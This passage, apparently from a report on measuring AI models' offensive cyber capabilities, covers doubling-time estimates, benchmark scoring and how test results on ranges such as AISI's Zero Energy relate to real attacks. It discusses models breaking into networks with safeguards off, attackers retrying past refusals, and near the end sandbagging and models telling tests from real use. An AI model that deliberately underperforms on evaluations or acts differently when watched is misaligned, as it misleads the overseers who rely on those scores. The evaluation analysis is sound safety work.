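The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates, usually keeping only models that set a record when they came out. If horizons grow exponentially, their base-2 logarithms lie on a straight line, and the doubling time is one divided by its slope. For example, three invented record-holders might have horizons of 10 minutes at the start, 18 minutes after five months and 60 minutes after twelve. The best-fitting line through their logarithms rises by 0.217 a month, so the horizon doubles every 4.6 months. With so few points,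 one unusual model can change the trend. Leaving out the last model gives a doubling time of 5.9 months, and leaving out the first gives 4.0.

### Errors in the expert times

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and AISI has few human timings for them.

Some timing errors don't affect the trend. If every task takes half as long as the testers think, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. Errors confined to the long tasks do change the doubling time. If horizons appear to grow from 15 minutes to 8 hours over 20 months, they double five times, or once every four months. But if the experts overestimated the time the longest tasks take by a factor of two, the true final horizon is 4 hours and the doubling time is five months.

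Peters's first study had the other kind of error. It found that the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. Peters anchored his other estimates of human time to Cybench's figures, which record the first team to solve each puzzle and so are faster than a typical expert's. In a discussion of the study, he accepted that this might explain much of the difference between his horizons and METR's longer ones for software. He later acknowledged that he had also run each model only once per task and relied heavily on AI to estimate human times. All of his long tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

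Peters's work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which repeated the study on a larger scale, with 291 tasks and ten professionals. According to Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452*, the professionals calibrated the time estimates, and the tasks included known flaws in real software as well as competition puzzles.

### Doubling times from 2019 to 2026

Lyptus found that the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. That is a factor of 360, or about eight and a half doublings in seven years. Each doubling therefore took about 9.9 months, close to the reported 9.8.

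AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. It chose late 2024 because that was when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared. AISI also recalculated the estimate leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. From METR's software results, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months.

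These differences look small, but they compound:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| AISI, year to July 2026 | 67–91 days | 16–44 times |

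A one-hour horizon would grow to just under three hours in a year under AISI's November estimate, and to almost six hours under its February estimate. After two years, it would reach 8 hours under the November estimate and 34 hours under the February one.

Progress soon outpaced both forecasts. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours takes almost five doublings, or 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. About half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, so the comparison exaggerates the jump a little, but correcting for this would still leave both forecasts too low.

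In May, AISI could not tell whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Later evidence favours a faster trend. It includes AISI's July comparison of token budgets (the last row of the table) and its December description of a "rapid advance" since April on its simulated networks. But a trend fitted to a single year that contains one big jump will look steep whatever happens next. If the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, as the July study found with its larger budget, it would grow from 14 hours to more than 2,000 within a year. That is about a year of an expert's full-time work, and nobody has tasks that could test such a forecast.

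Differences in token budget can also hide progress or be mistaken for it. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus estimated, so a trend that mixed the two budgets could be wrong by that much.

### Estimating ability without a stopwatch

CAISI avoids human timings by using item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner can work out which questions are hard from which students get them right, and how good the students are from which questions they answer. CAISI treats AI models as the students and tasks as the questions. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

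*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. A model that skipped some tasks can still get a score, because other models' results help establish the difficulty of the tasks it did attempt.

The time-horizon curve is the same equation with human time *t* in place of difficulty. If a task's difficulty δ is *b* · log₂ *t*, then a model's ability θ is *b* · log₂ *h*, where *h* is its time horizon. The time-horizon method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty from the models' own results, but its scale means little to a layperson. Peters defends time horizons because a policymaker can understand what it means for a model to complete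 a six-minute task half the time.

CAISI scales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, and a 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which covered five subjects, DeepSeek scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. For a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, these scores imply a 76% chance for Opus 4.6 and a 93% chance for GPT-5.5.

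CAISI makes a separate fit for cyber capability alone. To draw the trend, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then takes every model since OpenAI's o1 that beat all earlier models from the same country, and fits a straight line to their scores. It draws a band around the line that contains every plausible straight trend at every date. Using only record-holders probably places the line slightly too high, because a model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record.

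Epoch AI applies a related method to published scores from about fifteen benchmarks and calls the result the Cyber-ECI, after its general Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A model's lead in months is the time from its release to the date when the trend line reaches its score. If the line rises by 2 points a month and a model scores 14 points above it, the model is 7 months ahead. If the true slope is 1.5 points a month, the same score is more than 9 months ahead, and if it is 3 points, less than 5. Uncertainty about the slope is one reason Epoch AI's interval is so wide. The intervals for the two models overlap, but this is weak evidence that the models were equally good, because both intervals depend on the same line and much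 of the uncertainty probably affects them equally.

An index also depends on which results it includes. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench. Leaving out other results may have lowered its score. Epoch AI couldn't use the model's success on AISI's industrial network because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. It also left out some new exploit results from Anthropic, partly because nobody knew the highest achievable score.

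### How a series ends

Both methods fail when a model solves nearly everything. The curve fitted to estimate a time horizon has to fall at some task length, but if the model succeeds on the longest tasks, the data don't show where. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so any horizon beyond that is an extrapolation. AISI reports very large upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

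Even below that length, six long tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate well. Suppose a model can solve 80% of all eight-hour hacking tasks, and either always or never solves a given one. It would solve all six tasks in a random sample about 26% of the time. Testers would need to see a model solve 14 out of 14 such tasks before they could be 95% confident that it can solve more than 80% of them.

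The same problem makes ability scores less precise as a model nears a perfect score. On a 40-task test, the score of a model that solves 20 tasks has a standard error of about 55 points on CAISI's scale. The error rises to about 90 points at 36 tasks solved and about 175 at 39. If the model solves all 40, the estimate has no upper limit.

In spring 2026, many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, and the two models looked alike. Epoch AI could measure the gap between them once ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* predicts that simulated networks without active defenders will saturate too, as the puzzle benchmarks have.

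### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test is no longer useful, a programme can switch to harder tasks, but the trend then starts again. Using one set of tasks for every model isn't an option either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call that a mistake because each benchmark is a product of its era. The solution is to run some models on both the old test and the new one.

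Suppose model A solves 50% of an old 40-task test and model B solves 90%. B then solves 20% of a new test and model C solves 60%. If the tasks within each test are equally hard, B's odds of solving a task on the old test are 9 to 1 and A's are 1 to 1, so B's odds are nine times A's. On the new test, C's odds are 1.5 and B's are 0.25, so C's are six times B's. Multiplying the two ratios puts C's odds at 54 times A's, a lead of 693 points on CAISI's scale, although A and C never took the same test.

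The weak point is model B, whose 36 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 77% to 96%. Its lead over A could therefore be anywhere from about 210 to 550 points, and that error carries over to the score of every model on the new test. A link model that scored 70% on the old test would have an interval about a third narrower in points. Programmes should therefore introduce the new test while the old one still works, and run several models with middling scores on both.

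AISI's Zero Energy network is hard to link because each OpenAI model solved it either in every completed run or in none. Success rates of 0% and 100% show that the newer models are better, but in an item response model they fit either a moderate difference in ability or an enormous one. The number of steps completed, or the time taken, would make a better link.

CAISI keeps Cybench and CVE-Bench in its calculation as "historical benchmarks", alongside ExploitBench and its own set of puzzles. The mix of old and new tests lets it distinguish between weaker models as well as between stronger ones. Epoch AI's index likewise includes two easy tests that Lyptus ran, one of which only requires models to translate plain English into computer commands. AISI takes a simpler approach for some comparisons, using a fixed subset of 70 of its 96 current tasks so that it can include older models.

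A combined trend assumes that the tests measure the same ability, which is only roughly true for hacking. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, while GPT-5.5 scored higher on the puzzles, by 71% to 66%. The gap on the puzzles could be luck, but the gap on ExploitBench is far too large for that. A single ability score has to fall somewhere between these results, and it would shift in favour of Mythos Preview if another exploit test were added, or GPT-5.5 if more puzzles were. A programme that publishes a combined trend should also publish one for each skill, especially when the skills matter for different decisions.

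### How far behind open-weight models are

Testers measure how far an open-weight model is behind the leading closed models by finding a closed model that performed about as well and comparing the two release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched on AISI's puzzles Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few networks and many puzzles.

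The headline range makes DeepSeek V4 Pro look closer to the frontier than the detailed results do. On the puzzles it matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On The Last Ones it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model at hacking, so its gap on that test was more than seven months. The range is fairly accurate for the best open-weight model, which is the one defenders have to worry about.

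AISI compared the models at equal numbers of tokens, but some models' tokens cost attackers much less. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run. Where failed attempts do the attacker little harm, the gap between the models could be much smaller at equal cost than at equal tokens.

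### Kimi K3 and the models after it

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American testers examined it together before then. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for exploit development and for The Last Ones, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the average for the leading US models on ExploitBench:

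| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The joint assessment gives no gap in months, and a single number would be hard to defend because the gap depends on the measure. Kimi K3 was about level on average steps with Opus 4.6, which was five months older and averaged 16 in AISI's April tests. It was three months behind Mythos Preview when judged by the first complete success. It never took full control of a browser, which Mythos Preview had done in April, so the gap on that measure was still growing. The testers' combined ability score doesn't settle the size of the gap, because for Kimi K3 it depends entirely on ExploitBench and has a wide confidence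 interval.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits by itself, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. By that standard, the gap between the two models was between four and five months. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued that such models need stronger safeguards, but they note that CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

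Epoch AI's index gives a longer gap. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August puts the equivalent closed model in January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. Counting back from October, the month under which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the finding, puts it in March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the result as matching closed models "from 6-7 months ago", and a reader in late October could easily count back from that month instead of August. Reports of a gap should always give both models' names and release dates.

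The Anthropic and Epoch AI results needn't conflict, because a model can reach a threshold, such as building one complete exploit, well before its average score over fifteen benchmarks rises to match. The first time a model reaches the threshold is the more useful measure for warning about new attacks, while the average is better for judging how many attackers will succeed.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October, and its weights followed in November. It matched June's Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

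| Tester and measure | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, puzzles | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4–5 months |
| Lee and Barry, Cyber-ECI | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
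| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

Open-weight models were 5.7 months behind the best closed models on Lyptus's time horizons, which fits the same range. Lyptus's doubling time was also 5.7 months, so open-weight models were completing tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

The estimates don't show the gap narrowing steadily during 2026, and they are subject to biases in both directions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of general capability, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that testers who rent an open-weight model from an outside host may get a degraded version, which would make the gap look too large. CAISI avoided that problem with GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own servers and reproducing two of the developer's scores. AISI made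 no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

It isn't clear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other subjects. The Decoder suggests that they might be because of distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. US officials have accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied material would contain little about attacks. Epoch AI's figures fit that explanation, since Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a shorter general gap than Lee and Barry later found for hacking. But CAISI's figures for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 show a smaller gap in hacking (four months) than overall (six months). The explanation may therefore apply to Moonshot's Kimi K3 but not to Z.ai's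 models.

A planner should assume a lag of about four months. Underestimating the lag would mean rushing some repairs, while overestimating it would leave systems exposed to a capability that anyone can download. The repairs in the earlier example took seven months in all, so a four-month lag would leave those operators exposed for three months.

### Public trackers

Few organisations need to build such a trend themselves, because several groups already publish one. Epoch AI maintains its index and a page on the open-weight gap. CAISI has published new trend charts with its assessments of major Chinese models, and AISI occasionally updates its estimates. The University of California, Berkeley, hosts a Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory that gathers results from many cyber benchmarks. The consultancy Booz Allen publishes a Cyber Weapon Index that ranks models by how much of an attack they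 can carry out.

A tracker's reliability depends on the benchmarks it uses, so Epoch AI has started to grade them. In one round in October 2026, it rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to rate four others. Anyone who relies on a combined index should check how much of it comes from benchmarks that were rated as flawed or could not be rated.

Trackers also have to revise past estimates, because new models change the estimated difficulty of old tasks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) handles this well. It reprints the original report unchanged and puts the new rankings in a dated addendum that identifies the results they replace. Official testers are less consistent. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month gave GLM-5.2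 a score of 24.4%. The three-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and it is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on that test. A tracker should store every past estimate with its date, task list and settings, so that users can separate a change in the models from a change in the measurement.

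## Judging what a score says about real attacks

A trend line shows how fast models are improving on tests, but a water company is concerned with whether somebody is now more likely to break into its systems. That depends partly on the model and partly on things no tester controls. An attacker has to get the model to comply, want the target enough to pay for the attempt, get past the target's security, avoid detection, and finish before the owner fixes the flaw.

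| Step | What has to be true | How far tests cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker can use the model without its safeguards getting in the way | Developers measure refusals, usually separately from skill |
| Willingness and cost | The attack is worth the money and the risk of getting caught | Testers report computing costs, but no benchmark covers motives |
| Hardened systems | The model can beat protections that are switched on and up to date | Partly: the newest tests keep many protections, but not all |
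| Active defenders | Nobody notices the intruder and throws it out in time | Hardly at all |
| Speed of patching | The flaw is still there when the attacker arrives | Not covered, because it depends on the target |

An invented example shows how much the untested steps matter. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year with a model whose safeguards stop all but 1,000. Half of those reach a system whose owner hasn't fixed the relevant flaw. The model gets into 40% of those systems, and 30% of the break-ins go unnoticed for long enough to do damage. That makes 60 damaging attacks a year. A new model that got in every time would raise the total to 150. If the criminals instead found a reliable way around the old model's safeguards, the total would be 600, with no change in any capability score.

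The calculation also assumes that the steps are unrelated, which is optimistic. Organisations that patch slowly probably tend to monitor their networks poorly too. If all the organisations that would miss an intruder were among those that hadn't patched, the estimate would rise from 60 attacks to 120.

### What AISI tested on Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, with the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the simulated network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines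 run automated security software.

The model started on a machine connected to this network, with hacking tools but no login. AISI told it only its goal, which was to gain control of the research section's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled password of the main administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, which had planted weaknesses.

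A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 has a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, but only on the network tested. A model that always succeeded on half of all similar networks and never on the other half would have a 50% chance of scoring 12 out of 12 on a network chosen at random. AISI would learn more about companies in general by running the model once on each of twelve networks than by running it twelve times on one.

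### What the test conditions change

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get access to these capabilities. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's released version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help than the version AISI tested, and that users who want broader access go through extra vetting.

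In OpenAI's published tests of such safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once 59% of the time. But OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which may make later attempts harder, so a refusal rate for single requests can't show how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

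Zero Energy also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and a model that experiments on a network for that long would give an attentive team many chances to notice it. The nearest available evidence on whether models can avoid detection is Irregular's separate set of evasion tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, about the same as Sol.

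However, some real organisations are no better guarded than the test network. Red teams (authorised attackers) from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, broke into two critical infrastructure organisations and gained control of their networks' central account systems. Only one of their security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). The lack of defenders on Zero Energy therefore matters much more for a bank with a round-the-clock security team than for a town council where nobody checks the alarms at weekends.

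The setup error, a mistake in the router's configuration, let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The runs therefore show that the models can get from a foothold to control of the research systems, but not that they can get the foothold. This is still a concern for companies, because a real attacker can often get a foothold by tricking an employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

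Other conditions made the network easier to attack. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on its simulated machines. One of these, Credential Guard, protects login secrets, so it might have blocked some routes to the administrator's password. The systems also lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Many real companies are two months behind on fixes, so this may be the most realistic feature of the test. But the models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up flaws that had become public during those two months.

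The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old forgotten machines. This could have made the task easier, because the models had less to search, or harder, because they had fewer mistakes to exploit. Most companies now rely on cloud services to check who is logging in, and Zero Energy provides little evidence of how well models can attack those services.

### How the headlines treated the result

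Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and Constantin both put the five-hour time in their headlines. That time comes from the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, while the median run took almost three times as long and cost $168. A security team deciding how quickly it must be able to respond can reasonably use the fastest run as a guide, but someone comparing two models needs the medians.

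Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. To compare AI with human attackers, AISI would have to give human experts the same network and starting point.

Neither of those headlines mentions the safeguards, the missing security team or the setup error, and nor does *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Constantin's article does cover the safeguards and the setup error. The abstract that the AI Security Institute published with its technical report includes a warning about the safeguards but omits the other two conditions. The wording "AI takes over unguarded test network in 15 hours with safeguards off" would have fitted in a headline or the abstract.

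### The NCSC's response and the attacks it was seeing

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh, argues that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

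This advice is good even if Zero Energy doesn't resemble a real company, because it also protects against ordinary attackers. But the test is weak evidence for the part about internet exposure, since the setup error let the models skip the internet-facing machines. The NCSC had better evidence for that part from real incidents.

A week earlier, the agency had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were combining automated hacking software written for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. These attackers didn't need a model that could solve Zero Energy, and OpenAI's vetting wouldn't have stopped anyone using an open model.

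In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Lower costs can still change whom they attack. Suppose a small firm would pay a $2,000 ransom after one attempt in ten, so each attempt earns $200 on average. A skilled criminal wouldn't spend a week working for $200, but that amount would cover a $168 run if the price on Zero Energy carried over to the firm's network.

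The evidence on the total number of attacks is less clear. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is consistent with the NCSC's later statement. An increase from 5 AI-assisted attacks a month to 20, for example, would be a marked rise but would barely change a national total. Some AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced attacks that the same criminals would have carried out by hand.

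Patching may have helped to keep the total down. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in October. Those fixes protect only the organisations that install them, and attackers can use each one to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. A capability score can't be used to predict whether defenders will install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws.

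### FrontierCyber and attacks on real products

AISI's Zero Energy network is realistic but invented. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real phones, routers, databases and other products, with their normal defences where the test setup allows. Each challenge specifies the system, the model's starting position and a goal, such as reading the messages on a phone. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model usually proves success by recovering a hidden value that it can reach only by achieving the goal.

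The design is meant to be as repeatable as a benchmark built on known flaws and as realistic as a search for new flaws in real software. Such searches are hard to repeat because the results depend on who looked, where and for how long. Finding a flaw doesn't show that an attack would work, because the faulty code may not run in a normal setup of the product, or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

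The price of this realism is that nobody knows how hard each challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as how closely people have already examined the code and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then compares its predictions with what the models achieve. These are Irregular's results for two OpenAI models:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
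|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Astra did much better than Sol, but the difficulty labels look unreliable. Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is therefore less informative on its own than when compared with Sol's score on the same challenges. The zero on Elite challenges is hard to interpret because Irregular doesn't report how many there are.

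Real products also change, and a challenge may become easier or harder once somebody publishes a flaw or a fix. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same dated snapshot of the benchmark, and recommends testing them at the same time. Astra and Sol were tested on the same snapshot, but the results don't include the dates of the runs.

Three of Astra's discoveries show that solved challenges can pose very different levels of danger. All three are evidence of skill, but only one, a new flaw in a widely used database system, was close to a complete attack. It would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. The flaw was present in the latest version, so every exposed server was at risk until its owner installed a fix. Astra also took control of a process in a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would need a second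 flaw to escape. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them, but an attacker would first have to get such an app onto the phone.

Irregular and AISI both tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's view that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, because one way to meet that threshold is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets".

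The two findings can both be right. Zero Energy was well defended by the standards of an ordinary company, but some of its protections were off and its software was out of date. Irregular's "fully hardened" presumably means something stricter. OpenAI's definition of the threshold doesn't specify how hardened a target has to be, so the disagreement may be mostly about what "hardened" means. Testers could avoid this confusion by listing the protections that were on. Irregular's finding is somewhat reassuring for well-maintained systems, but a failure within one budget doesn't rule out success with a larger one.

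### Comparing scores with field evidence on Mythos Preview

The other way to judge a score is to see what happens when people use the model. Mythos Preview is a good case because its test results put it well ahead of the trend and Anthropic gave it to dozens of organisations in April 2026. The main field evidence is Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

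The timing fits both the model's release and the rise in spending on searches, which included Anthropic's free credits and a similar OpenAI programme. Suppose the 21 organisations normally recorded 100 such flaws a month and recorded 362 in May. If they spent no more than before, they recorded 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar. If they spent three times as much, they recorded only 1.2 times as many per dollar. If they spent five times as much, they recorded 28% fewer per dollar, which could happen even with a better model because the easiest flaws are found first. We can't tell from the counts alone which case is closest to the truth.

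Flaws take time to appear in public records, which adds to the uncertainty. Some of April's increase may come from work done before the programme began, and some of the flaws the model found were probably still missing from the records in May. A fair comparison would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws each finds.

Mythos Preview's results were less dramatic on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that turned out to be false. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems to a more advanced degree than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. If almost nothing was left to find, a brilliant model and a mediocre one would produce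 similar reports, as they would similar scores on a saturated benchmark. The result suggests that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws, but it is much weaker evidence of how Mythos Preview would do on neglected code.

The maintainers also said there weren't many false positives, and Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, reported the same. At curl, four of the five reports were wrong, so "not many" must refer to the number of false reports, not their share. A high share is expected in code with few flaws left. The number matters more to a small team of volunteers, who can check five reports in a reasonable time but not five hundred.

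Epoch AI attributes the low number of false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. If so, the high exploit scores did predict a practical benefit, although not the one people were arguing about. The model saved time on checking, even if it found few flaws that older models would have missed.

Other partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a company's own systems) in under three weeks, but this included work by OpenAI's models. These reports from experienced teams are useful, but none is a controlled comparison. By contrast, the startup AISLE says small open models can recognise several of the flaws that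 Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

Overall, the field evidence supports the test results on exploit development but does not establish how large the advance in discovering flaws was. The evidence also mostly concerns defenders. When an organisation finds and fixes a flaw, its software becomes safer, so the May figure of 262% does not measure how much the danger increased.

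### How tests can understate the risk

Most of the conditions on Zero Energy made the models look more dangerous than they would be in public use. Others made them look less dangerous, and AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve it. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and criminals can combine a model's work with their own.

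A low score on a hard test is especially easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it solved 34 of Irregular's challenges on real products, and AISI notes that it might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sol's failure on Zero Energy doesn't show that an organisation with weaker security than the test network would be safe from it.

Many organisations do have weaker security. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left UK organisations exposed. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in summer 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A carefully built range may have no exposed passwords, so a test on it can miss the easiest way into a real company.

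Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, could also make a score too low. Nobody has documented it on cyber tests, but testers can't rule it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

### Questions to ask of a published score

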